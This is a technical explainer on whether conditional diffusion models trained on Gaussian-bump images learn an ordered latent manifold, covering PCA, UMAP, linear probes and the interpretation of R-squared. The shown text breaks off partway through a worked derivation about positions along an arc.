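# Testing whether a generative model has learned a continuous latent manifold: linear probes, R-squared and label recovery from generated images

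## Continuous latent variables and the Gaussian-bump test task

A latent variable helps to produce data but does not appear in the data directly, so an observer has to infer it. For example, a photograph of a ball on a table records only the brightness of pixels. But if the camera and light stay fixed, the ball's left-right and forward-back positions account for nearly all the difference between photographs. Both positions are continuous, since the ball can move by any amount, and a small move changes the photograph only a little.

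A grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, one for each pixel. The images of a single small object in every possible position form a two-dimensional sheet in that space. This sheet is an example of a manifold, which is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that is nearly flat at close range even if it bends on a larger scale.

Each layer of a neural network that generates such images outputs a list of numbers, called its activations. As the object's position varies smoothly, the activations trace a curve or surface called the latent manifold. Researchers have found similar shapes in language models. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that activations for the days of the week lie in order around a loop, and so do the model's output probabilities. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*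 (2026) reports that a language model represents a count of characters along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of its activations.

### Neighbouring positions or unrelated cases

A network can generate correct images without any such order. Take ten positions along a line, numbered 1 to 10. One network might give each position its own pattern of activations, at right angles to all the others, so that position 3 is as far from position 4 as from position 9. Another network might place the ten patterns along a line, so that 3 lies one step from 4 and six steps from 9. Both codes can produce the right image for all ten positions, but only the second has an obvious place for a position that was absent from training, such as 3.5. There are also intermediate codes in which only the patterns of close neighbours overlap, so distances grow for a few steps and then level off.

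A trained network could place neighbouring positions next to each other in its activations or store them as unrelated cases. *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024) examines which of these happens for an object with two coordinates, x and y. The network could also memorise every combination of x and y, or it could learn the two coordinates separately and combine them, which would be a factorized representation. Factorizing leaves far fewer cases to learn. With K possible values for each coordinate, there are K² combinations but only 2K separate values, so for K = 320 the network would learn 640 cases instead of 102,400. A network might learn the order of positions without factorizing the coordinates, or the reverse.

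A model could realistically memorise its training data in this task. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave image-generating networks x and y as separate inputs and held back a block of combinations from training. Although the inputs were already factorized, the networks did not combine them properly for the held-back combinations. They produced images with several objects instead of one, and these images approximately matched sums of the networks' outputs for combinations in the training set.

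### How a conditional diffusion model generates an image

The 2024 experiments use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The forward process, which usually involves no learning, adds noise to a training image in small steps until almost only noise remains. A neural network learns the reverse process. The network is trained so that the images at each reverse step follow roughly the same distribution as the images at the corresponding forward step (Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger, *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*, 2024).

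The specific type is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM, in the form that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical for high-quality images. Write I₀ for a clean image, ε for an image of independent Gaussian noise, and Iₜ for the noisy image at step t. Then

Iₜ = √aₜ · I₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with the variance of the added noise rising from 0.0001 to 0.02 per step. On that schedule the weight on the clean image, √aₜ, is about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000.

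The formula simplifies training because it gives the noisy image at any step without computing the earlier ones. The training procedure picks an image, a random step t and a random ε, and computes Iₜ. The network takes Iₜ and t and outputs an estimate of ε, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a small amount of fresh noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the result as a gradual refinement from coarse structure to fine detail.

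A conditional diffusion model has one more input, a label c that describes the desired image. The training loss becomes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(Iₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. For the tests in question the label is a position. Generation begins from noise that contains no object at all, so the starting image cannot indicate which position the user wants. That information has to come through the label, and the network has to turn two numbers into an object at the right place on the canvas.

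Ho and colleagues call diffusion models latent variable models, but by latents they mean the noisy images I₁, I₂ and so on, each as large as the original. The latent manifold is instead in the activations of the denoising network.

### The bump images

Liang and colleagues built their dataset from the simplest object they could vary smoothly: one dark, round, blurred spot on a white background, which they call a Gaussian bump. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. For a bump centred at (μx, μy), the brightness of the pixel at (x, y) is

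v(x, y) = 255 × (1 − exp(−(x − μx)²/4σ² − (y − μy)²/4σ²))

where 0 is black, 255 is white and σ sets the width. (The general formula allows a different width in each direction, but within a dataset they are equal.) With σ = 1 and a bump centred exactly on a pixel, that pixel has brightness 0. The pixel next to it has brightness 56, and the pixels two, three and four steps away have 161, 228 and 250, so the bump fades out within about four pixels. The usual Gaussian formula has a 2 where this one has a 4, which makes the bump about 1.4 times as wide as the value of σ suggests.

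The pair (μx, μy) is the image's label. Each coordinate can take any value from 0 to 32, whereas pixels sit only at whole numbers, from (1, 1) in the top left corner to (32, 32) in the bottom right. The shading still reflects positions between pixels. If a bump with σ = 1 starts centred on a pixel and moves a tenth of a pixel to the right, the pixel to the right of the starting point darkens from 56 to 47 and the pixel to the left lightens from 56 to 67. When the bump is at the edge of the canvas, part of it is cut off.

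A dataset consists of bumps at positions spaced d apart across the whole canvas. At d = 0.1 there are 320 positions in each direction and 102,400 images in all. There are 4,096 images at d = 0.5 and 1,024 at d = 1.0. Liang and colleagues trained models with d and σ each between 0.1 and 1.0. Liang, Liu and colleagues used d = 0.1 and σ = 1.0 by default in a follow-up later in 2024, *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*.

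Spacing and width together determine how much neighbouring images overlap, and Liang and colleagues argue that this overlap carries the spatial information a network needs to form an ordered manifold. To measure it, they invert two images so that the bumps are bright, multiply them pixel by pixel and compare the size of the result with that of a single bump. For smooth bumps a distance D apart, the measure equals exp(−D²/16σ²). With σ = 1, that is 0.94 at a distance of one pixel, 0.37 at four and 0.02 at eight. Beyond that it is almost zero, so the pixel-by-pixel difference between two bumps is about the same whether they are 10 or 25 pixels apart. The pixels therefore show which positions are close neighbours but contain almost no information about longer distances. A network that relied on them alone would have to assemble the whole manifold from local overlaps. At σ = 0.1, the bump shrinks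 to roughly a single pixel, and bumps one pixel apart do not overlap. The argument is plausible, although there was no strong correlation between σ and performance in the same experiments.

### The network and its inputs

The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts called skip connections between the two halves. Shrinking the image lets later layers combine information from distant parts of it. The skip connections carry fine detail to the enlarging half, which would otherwise have to rebuild it from a very small grid.

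The version that Liang and colleagues trained has three downsampling blocks followed by three upsampling blocks. Each block changes the resolution, then applies a series of convolutions with normalisation and a nonlinear function. Self-attention layers between the blocks let every location in the image exchange information with every other. If each downsampling block halves the grid's width and height, as is usual, 32 by 32 pixels become 4 by 4 at the narrowest point, the bottleneck.

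Liang and colleagues study the output of the layer they number 4 because signals at the bottleneck, where one might expect a compact map of positions, were weak in most of their experiments. The follow-up suggests that skip connections are the likely cause, since they let information travel around the bottleneck. The layer 4 results describe only that layer, and other layers may arrange the positions differently.

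A positional encoding turns each of the label's two coordinates into a longer list of numbers before it enters the network. The standard sinusoidal encoding of a number p consists of the pairs sin(ωp) and cos(ωp) for a range of frequencies ω, from fast to very slow. At ω = 1, position 16 becomes (−0.29, −0.96) and position 16.1 becomes the nearby point (−0.38, −0.92), while position 26 becomes (0.76, 0.65), on the far side of the unit circle. This pair repeats every 6.3 pixels, and the slower frequencies distinguish positions that share the same pair at ω = 1. The timestep t gets the same kind of encoding. The model joins the three lists, which are equally long, into one vector and feeds it to each of the network's six blocks.

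Liang and colleagues chose this design over a separate trainable embedding at each block to preserve the continuity of the labels. With the sinusoidal encoding, nearby positions have similar inputs even before training, and every block receives these inputs directly. An ordered manifold in layer 4 could therefore come partly from the encoding and partly from what the network learned from the images. If each position had started from an arbitrary code, any order among the activations would have come from training.

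Each model trained for 320,000 steps, which took about six hours on Nvidia A100 hardware. Liang and colleagues ran every configuration with three random seeds and kept the run with the best final accuracy. They mention that some seeds never produced a meaningful manifold at some widths, and that this happened more often with wider spacing. The published figures therefore reflect good runs, and an average run may do worse.

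### Why the task is so small

The Gaussian-bump task is a useful test because the researcher knows the true label of every image exactly. In a collection of photographs, someone would have to estimate each object's position, and lighting, viewpoint and background would also vary. If a regression on the activations failed, the cause could be the network, the estimates or an unrecorded variable. In a bump image, the two coordinates of its center determine every pixel once σ is fixed. The researcher can also thin out the data or remove chosen positions, and know exactly what the network was not trained on.

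The task's drawback is its lack of realism. The researchers note in the follow-up that natural images are far more complex and can combine their parts in many ways at once. If a network failed to order the positions of a single spot, there would be little reason to expect order in harder cases, but success does not establish that a large text-to-image model arranges its concepts in the same way.

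Because the labels are exact, researchers can test both the model's activations and the images it generates, which Liang and colleagues compare to recording an animal's neural activity and its behaviour. For the internal test, researchers fit a probe, a simple model (here a linear regression), to predict position from the trained network's activations, usually after reducing them to a few dimensions. They then measure how much of the variation in position the predictions account for. For the output test, they use only the generated image, estimating the centre of the bump from the pixels and checking whether it is close to the requested position.

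## Reducing a layer's activations to a few dimensions

The internal test starts with a table that has one row for each generated image. Each row lists every number that the chosen layer outputs at one step of the generation. A convolutional layer outputs a grid with one value per channel at each location, so an 8 by 8 grid with 128 channels gives a row of 8,192 numbers. The researcher chooses the layer, the step and the images, and then usually compresses each row to two or three coordinates without using the position labels, which are used only in the probe.

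### Layer, timestep and sample

Liang and colleagues chose layer 4 because the signal at the bottleneck was weak. Every block in their networks receives the label directly, so position information does not have to pass through the bottleneck. Other U-Nets may differ. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) cites a finding by Kwon and colleagues that the bottleneck can hold semantic representations, and *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) places the main denoising activity of U-Nets at the bottleneck.

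Trying many layers is more systematic. Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained a diffusion model on plankton images and fitted a separate linear classifier at each of 12 places in the enlarging half of the U-Net and at a range of noise levels. They left out the bottleneck because they expected it to lose the small details that distinguish species, so their results don't show how well it would have worked. They also averaged each channel over the whole grid, leaving one number per channel. This is reasonable for identifying a species, but for a position label it would discard any information carried by where on the grid the activity occurs.

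The timestep seems to matter less in the bump task than in larger models. In the follow-up study, Liang and colleagues recorded activations at the last step of generation and saw no noticeable difference at other steps. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, probed Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, for the depth of a scene and the outline of its main object. They fitted probes at all 16 self-attention layers and all 15 sampling steps, and the scores rose steeply over the first five steps before levelling off. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that the features representing a concept shift during denoising from the shrinking blocks of a U-Net towards the middle and enlarging blocks. The bump task probably differs because its network receives the exact position at every step, whereas a text prompt doesn't specify most of the layout, so the model has to determine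 it during sampling.

The bump studies recorded activations during generation, so each row's label is the requested position, even if the bump appeared somewhere else. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (2025) instead adds noise to an existing image and runs the network on it once, at step 50 of 1,000. The label then describes an actual image, but the activations come from a single denoising step, and the network does not generate an image.

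In the first bump study, Liang and colleagues generated 500 images with labels drawn at random from the training set. They repeated this every 6,400 training steps, giving about 50 sets of activations per run. The follow-up used 1,024 labels on a 32 by 32 grid. An even grid is safer for methods that depend on neighbouring points, because a random sample has gaps that can look like gaps in the manifold.

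### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which the rows of the table vary most. Suppose a layer has only two outputs, and its activations are (1, 1), (1, 5), (3, 7) and (7, 7) for an object at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a line.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average row, here (3, 5). The rows become (−2, −4), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2).
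2. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/(n − 1), where X is the centred table and n the number of rows. Each output has a variance of 8, and the covariance between them is 5.33.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has a variance of 13.33, and (1, −1)/√2 has 2.67.
4. Keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues and compute each row's coordinate along them. The first direction has 13.33/16, or 83%, of the total variance.

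The four positions have first coordinates of −4.2, −1.4, 1.4 and 4.2, which are in order and evenly spaced. Their second coordinates are 1.4, −1.4, −1.4 and 1.4. The original points lie on a bent path, and the second component contains the bend, so the path would look straight to someone who kept only the first component.

In a real layer, the variance is spread over many more directions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the first three components explain 43.8%, 29.8% and 7.8% of the variance at one point in a language model, so a three-coordinate embedding keeps 81% of it. The curves in such plots could be partly an effect of the projection, according to the same paper.

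PCA can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Points far apart in the embedding are therefore far apart in the activations, but points that look close may differ in a direction that PCA dropped. In Liang and colleagues' test with wrap-around positions, the activations formed two rings spread over the first four components, so keeping only three would have flattened one ring into a line.

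PCA has no random step, so the same table always gives the same embedding, apart from arbitrary signs, but it is sensitive to outliers. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) duplicated outliers in a dataset of developing worm cells, and an extra 1% significantly changed the PCA plot.

### UMAP

Both bump studies mainly used Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP). McInnes, Healy and Melville (*UMAP*, 2018) designed it to preserve neighbourhoods. UMAP first builds a graph that links each row to its k nearest neighbours, then arranges the rows in a few dimensions so that linked rows end up close together.

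The links have weights between 0 and 1. For row i, let ρ be the distance to its nearest neighbour. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight

exp(−(d − ρ)/s)

where UMAP picks s separately for each row so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights have to add up to 2. This gives s = 1.64 and weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. If the distances are 10, 20, 30 and 40, s becomes ten times as large and the weights stay exactly the same. They also stay the same for distances of 10.00, 10.01, 10.02 and 10.03. The graph therefore records the order and relative spacing of a row's neighbours, but loses both the overall scale and any distance that all the neighbours share.

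UMAP calculates two weights for the link between two rows, one from each row. These weights, a and b, can differ, and UMAP combines them as a + b − ab. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

The second stage usually starts from a rough layout computed from the graph. Two points at distance D in the layout have a similarity v = 1/(1 + αD^(2β)), where α and β are constants that depend on the settings. UMAP moves the points to reduce the sum over pairs of

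w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

where w is the pair's weight in the graph. The first term is large when linked rows are far apart, and reducing it pulls them together. The second is large when unlinked rows are close, and reducing it pushes them apart. Computing the push for every pair would take too long, so UMAP applies it to a random sample of points at each step. The steps shrink over time until the layout settles.

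The user sets the number of dimensions, the number of optimisation rounds, the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points in the layout. Using few neighbours captures fine detail but tends to break the manifold into pieces, while using many shows the overall shape but blurs the detail. McInnes and colleagues consider the minimum distance essentially aesthetic, which is reasonable for a picture, but it can also affect a regression on the coordinates because it changes how the points are spaced.

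UMAP's standard Python package uses 15 neighbours by default. For 500 random positions on the bump canvas, each position's 15 nearest neighbours lie within about three pixels, and for the grid of 1,024 they lie within about two. Bump images with σ = 1 still overlap strongly at those distances. UMAP could therefore lay out the whole canvas in order even if a layer preserved only this local overlap and made all longer distances about equal.

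Because of the random sampling, runs with different random seeds can give different layouts. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable. McInnes and colleagues found only modest variation on a dataset of a million cell measurements, where the embedding of a 5% subsample closely matched that of the full set. They advise care with fewer than 500 samples, and the first bump study used exactly 500. They also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, especially when there are few samples.

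### Distortion and how to measure it

UMAP can rescale distances so that tight and loose groups look alike. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) ran UMAP on two clusters of 500 points, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The clusters appeared at similar sizes in the embedding, as expected from the weight calculation above.

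The bump test has a more serious problem when points are all nearly the same distance apart. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares a real single-cell dataset with an artificial one in which all distances are almost equal. UMAP produced qualitatively similar pictures of the two, although the clusters moved around. Tiny changes to a set of 200 equidistant points led to completely different pictures. A network's activations are equidistant in this way if it gives every position its own pattern, at right angles to all the others. If such a code also contained a faint trace of the true order, UMAP could turn it into a convincing sheet. PCA would reveal the problem, because 500 equidistant points spread their variance evenly over 499 directions, so the first three components would hold only 0.6% of it.

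UMAP can also tear a continuous surface. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors*, attribute this to the neighbour graph, which can miss links across a thin part of the manifold. Hasan and colleagues tested four methods on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, with 2,000 points and small amounts of added noise. UMAP's results varied the most, and in some runs a narrow bridge in the embedding broke. Tearing may also have affected the results of *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), a study of a neural network for radio receivers. Clustering one layer's activations after UMAP gave 1,176 groups with no clear physical meaning, compared with 139 more interpretable groups without UMAP.

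Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the plots are counterproductive for exploratory analysis. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the embeddings lose distances but can still preserve neighbourhoods and classes. Preserving these only partly helps a linear probe, because its fit depends on how the whole manifold is laid out as well as on which points are neighbours.

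Two common scores, due to Venna and Kaski, measure how well an embedding preserves neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness falls when points are neighbours in the embedding but not in the original data, and continuity falls when original neighbours end up apart. In the notation of *ibUMAP* (2026), n is the number of points, k the number of neighbours and Z = 2/[nk(2n − 3k − 1)]. Then

trustworthiness = 1 − Z · Σ (r − k)

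The sum runs over all false neighbours, which are pairs of points that are k-nearest neighbours in the embedding but not in the original data, and r is the neighbour's rank in the original data. Continuity has the same form but sums over the lost neighbours and uses their ranks in the embedding. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A tear mainly lowers continuity, while a fold that brings distant positions together lowers trustworthiness.

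Trustworthiness can be high even when an embedding has sizeable errors. With n = 1,024 and k = 15, it would still be 0.97 if one of each point's 15 nearest neighbours in the embedding were only its 500th nearest in the activations.

Published comparisons use widely different data. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) scores the final-layer activations of a language model doing arithmetic, *AKRMap* (2025) scores joint embeddings of images and text, and *Social Life of Code* (2026) scores embeddings of code from software projects, including Ceph and PyTorch.

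| Source | Data | Trustworthiness, PCA | Trustworthiness, UMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Shape of Addition* | Language-model activations, k = 50 | 0.863 | 0.995 |
| *AKRMap* | Image and text embeddings, k = 20 | 0.724 | 0.860 |
| *Social Life of Code* | Ceph code | 0.617 | 0.614 |
| *Social Life of Code* | PyTorch code | 0.653 | 0.658 |

UMAP clearly leads in the first two rows but has practically no lead in the others, so its advantage has to be checked on the activations being studied. Neither score would detect whether UMAP had stretched one half of a sheet to twice the size of the other. *ScaleMAP* (2026) adds a test that picks three points at random and checks whether the embedding preserves which of the first two is closer to the third. This long-range check is arguably more relevant for a probe that has to recover position across the whole canvas.

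### Three routes to a probe

A researcher can fit the probe to all the activations, to the top PCA components or to the UMAP coordinates. Using all the activations discards nothing but makes memorisation easy. With 500 rows of 8,192 numbers, an ordinary linear regression can usually match any 500 labels exactly, even random ones. The researcher therefore has to penalise large weights and test the probe on rows left out of the fit.

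Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compared this route with PCA. They predicted the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 language models, which have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers per layer. To check for memorisation, they fitted probes to the top principal components, which cut the number of probe parameters by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They needed more than a few components, because the first several mostly separated types of entity. Getting the predictions in the right order took fewer components than getting a high R-squared, the share of the label's variance that the predictions account for. Gurnee and Tegmark think the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe needs extra parameters to convert into degrees or years. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) is consistent with this,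 since it finds functions of a place's coordinates that are easier to predict linearly than latitude or longitude.

A probe on PCA coordinates is a restricted version of a probe on all the activations. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) converts the probe's weights w into equivalent weights on the full activations, Wᵀw, where the rows of W are the directions PCA kept. These put zero weight on every direction PCA dropped. So if position is linearly readable from three components, it is also linearly readable from the whole layer.

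A linear probe on UMAP coordinates can do better or worse than one on the full layer. If UMAP unrolls a Swiss roll into a flat sheet, the probe can recover position along the sheet, even though no linear function of the original activations could. If UMAP tears or bends the data, the probe can recover position less accurately than it would from the full layer. The embedding's arbitrary orientation doesn't matter, because a linear regression on all three coordinates gives the same predictions after any rotation or shift.

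Reduction makes the test stricter in one respect. Suppose that position accounts for 2% of a layer's variance and the random starting noise for most of the rest. A probe on the full activations could still recover position, but the top three components might leave it out entirely, and UMAP would mostly group images with similar noise. A good fit on a reduced embedding therefore suggests that position is one of the main things that vary in the layer. This standard is easier to meet in the bump task than it would be for photographs, because the clean images differ only in position.

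Using UMAP makes the score harder to reproduce. Liang and colleagues' description of their dimension reduction names the software and the three output dimensions, but not the number of neighbours, the minimum distance or the seed. If they fitted a new embedding at each checkpoint, some of the fluctuation in their training curves could come from UMAP rather than the network. Hasan and colleagues ran UMAP with five seeds on every version of their data, and doing the same here would show how much the score depends on the seed.

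Held-out tests also need care, because running UMAP on all 500 rows before setting some aside lets the test rows influence the coordinates. PCA produces a fixed formula, so a researcher can compute it from the training rows and apply it unchanged to the test rows, as *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) does for an image classifier. UMAP places all the points jointly, and Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) stress in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* that methods of this kind have no fixed map from input to embedding. Running UMAP on all the rows doesn't leak labels, but the resulting score measures how well the probe fills in missing labels within one embedding, which may differ from how well it would predict labels for new activations.

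In the first bump study, Liang and colleagues fitted and scored the regressions on the same 500 points. With only four parameters per coordinate, the regression could overfit only slightly, so the embedding is the more likely source of error. A stricter version would fit UMAP on the training rows alone and add the test rows afterwards. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes one way to do this, parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to compute the coordinates. The network can then embed new points without moving the old ones.

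## Regressing the label on the embedding: what R-squared measures

After reduction, each of the 500 generated images has three coordinates, u, v and w, and a known label, the requested x- and y-position. Liang and colleagues fitted two linear regressions on the three coordinates, one predicting x and one predicting y. For their main comparisons, they averaged the two R-squared values into one score.

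### Least squares and R-squared

The regression for x is

x̂ = b₀ + b₁u + b₂v + b₃w

where x̂ is the predicted position. Least squares picks the four numbers b₀ to b₃ that make the sum of (x − x̂)² over all the images as small as possible. R-squared is then

R² = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average position. The top of the fraction is the residual sum of squares, the error that remains after the regression. The bottom is the total sum of squares, which is the error from guessing the average position for every image. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the regression does no better than this guess.

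In the four-position example used for PCA, the first of the layer's two outputs, u, was 1, 1, 3 and 7 for an object at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average position is 2.5, so the total sum of squares is 5. Regressing position on u alone gives x̂ = 1.25 + 0.417u, which predicts positions of 1.67, 1.67, 2.5 and 4.17. The residual sum of squares is 0.83, so R-squared is 1 − 0.83/5 = 0.83. Regressing on the first principal component instead gives an R-squared of exactly 1, because the four positions are evenly spaced along it. The second component alone gives an R-squared of 0.

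Averaging the scores for x and y can hide a failure. A layer that orders positions from left to right but scrambles them vertically might score 0.99 for x and 0.01 for y. The average of 0.50 would look the same as a mediocre fit in both directions. It is better to report both scores, as Liang and colleagues did for training sets with unequal spacing in x and y. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a study of small networks trained on random walks over a grid, uses a joint R-squared, which adds the sums of squares across targets before dividing. On the bump canvas, the joint score would be almost the same as the average because x and y have nearly equal variance. In a wide, flat scene, it would mostly reflect the horizontal fit.

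### The chance level

Least squares finds some fit even if the labels have nothing to do with the embedding. With p slopes and n images, R-squared then averages

p/(n − 1)

which is 3/499, or about 0.006, for three coordinates and 500 images. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the full distribution for normally distributed errors, a beta distribution with parameters p/2 and (n − p − 1)/2. In this case, it implies that R-squared exceeds 0.016 about one time in twenty by luck. Almost any score worth reporting is far above that. This only rules out unrelated labels, however, and an untrained network can also score well above 0.006 because its inputs already contain the position.

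The chance level matters much more for larger probes. A regression on 100 principal components of the same 500 images would average 0.20 with random labels. *ExplainIt!* (2019), which describes a system for tracing the causes of faults from time series, considers 500 predictors and 1,000 rows, where the chance level is about 0.5. The usual correction is the adjusted R-squared,

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

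which averages zero when there is no relationship. For the bump probe it makes practically no difference, since 0.95 becomes 0.9497.

### In-sample and held-out scores

An in-sample R-squared, like the one in the first bump study, is computed on the same images used to fit the regression, while a held-out R-squared is computed on images left out of the fit. The in-sample score is too high because each image pulls the fitted line towards its own label.

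For a linear regression, there is a shortcut for measuring this optimism. Let eᵢ be an image's ordinary residual and hᵢ its leverage, the weight that its own label has in its prediction. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that refitting the regression without that image would change its error to

eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

so there is no need to run the regression 500 times. Leverage averages (p + 1)/n, which is 0.008 for the bump probe. Squared errors therefore grow by roughly 1.6% when each image is left out in turn, and an in-sample score of 0.95 falls to about 0.949.

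With few data points, the gap can be large. In the four-position example, the line through the first three positions predicts 6 for position 4. Leaving out each position in turn gives a total squared error of 6.08, which is more than the total sum of squares, so R-squared drops from 0.83 to −0.22.

In-sample R-squared cannot be negative, because least squares can always set the slopes to zero and predict the average label. On new data, the fitted model can do worse than the average. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the held-out score as a comparison between the fitted model and the average label as predictors. This score ranges from minus infinity to 1 and is negative when the average predicts better. Liang and colleagues describe their measure as running from 0 to 1, which is correct for the in-sample version they used.

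R-squared can be negative even when the activations contain the position. If a probe misses every position on the canvas by exactly 10 pixels in the same direction, its predictions correlate perfectly with the true positions, but R-squared is −0.17. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found something similar in a robot-control model. They fitted probes for an object's position in ordinary scenes and tested them on altered ones. The median scores were about −1.32 and −3.33 at two points in the model. New probes fitted to the altered scenes recovered much of the information in most cases. The paper plots scores below −1 as −1, which keeps the chart readable but hides how bad the worst failures are.

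The choice of baseline can also affect the score. *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (Žliobaitė and Tatti, 2016) points out that leaving out one image changes the average of the rest. Always predicting that average then gives an R² of 1 − n²/(n − 1)² for n images, which is −0.004 for 500 images but −0.78 for four. The paper's correction compares the probe with the average of the remaining images, which raises the four-position score from −0.22 to 0.32. With only a few labels, the choice between two reasonable definitions can therefore determine whether a probe appears to work at all.

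### Ridge penalties and grouped folds

When a probe has many inputs, researchers often add a penalty on large slopes. Ridge regression minimises

Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₚ²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the four-position example, λ = 2.67 reduces the slope from 0.417 to 0.375. The in-sample score barely changes, from 0.833 to 0.825, while the held-out score rises from −0.22 to 0.56. That value of λ happens to suit these four points very well. In practice, the researcher should choose λ by testing several values within the training data. *ExplainIt!* did this on purely random data, and the penalty it selected brought R-squared close to zero, where it should be.

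Ordinary least squares, with no penalty, is enough to regress the label on three UMAP coordinates using 500 images. The grid-walker study also used ordinary least squares to predict its targets from activations, because it had far more rows of data than activations per row.

Cross-validation splits the data into several folds and predicts each fold with a regression fitted to the others. Rows that are near-copies belong in the same fold. Two successive frames of a robot video are almost identical, so a random split could put one in the training data and the other in the test data. Ruiz and colleagues avoided this by keeping each episode within one of five folds. In the grid-walker study, many different walks reach the same place at the same time. One of its tests averaged the activations from those walks into a single row before splitting, so no combination of place and time appeared in both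 the training and test data. In the bump task, images of the same position generated from different noise belong in the same fold.

How the folds are combined matters more with grouping. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish pooling, which adds up the errors from all the folds before computing R-squared, from averaging each fold's R-squared. Suppose each fold is a strip of the canvas 4 pixels wide, and the typical error is 2.1 pixels. The pooled R-squared for x is 0.95, but a single strip's is −2.2, because x varies so little within a strip that guessing the strip's average would be more accurate than using the probe. Averaging the strips' scores would therefore make a decent probe look useless.

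### Converting R-squared to pixels

R-squared has no units, which makes it easy to compare between tasks but hard to judge. For labels spread evenly over a range of L pixels, the variance is L²/12. A canvas of 32 pixels has a variance of 85.3 and a standard deviation of 9.24 pixels, so

typical error = 9.24 × √(1 − R²)

where the typical error is the root mean square error in one coordinate.

| R-squared | Typical error in pixels |
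| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 6.5 |
| 0.80 | 4.1 |
| 0.90 | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.997 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 0.29 |

Even with an R-squared of 0.95, the error is 2.1 pixels, more than half the distance over which a bump with σ = 1 fades out. Reducing the error to half a pixel requires an R-squared of 0.997, and reducing it to 0.1 pixels, the spacing between training images in the densest dataset, requires 0.9999. Rounding R-squared to two decimals therefore removes most of the information about fine accuracy.

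A very crude code can have a high R-squared. A layer that records only which quarter of the canvas the bump is in, from left to right, has just four distinct states for x. A probe that guesses the middle of that quarter still has an R-squared of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94.

The R-squared that corresponds to a given error depends on the range of the labels. A typical error of 2.1 pixels gives an R-squared of 0.95 if the labels span a 32-pixel canvas, 0.80 if they span only 16 pixels, and 0.99 if they span 64. Two studies with the same R-squared may therefore have quite different errors in pixels, so reporting the typical error as well would help.

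### Positions along an arc

A linear probe makes errors when the embedding is curved, even if it has no random scatter. For example, suppose a label t is spread evenly between −a and a, and the embedding places it at the point (cos t, sin t). The positions then lie in order, evenly spaced, on a circular arc of length 2a.

The best linear prediction of t from these two coordinates uses only sin t. The cosine is the same for t and −t, so it has no linear relationship with the label. R-squared is therefore the squared correlation between t and sin t. It requires three averages:

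- the variance of t, which is a²/3
- the variance of sin t, which is 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)
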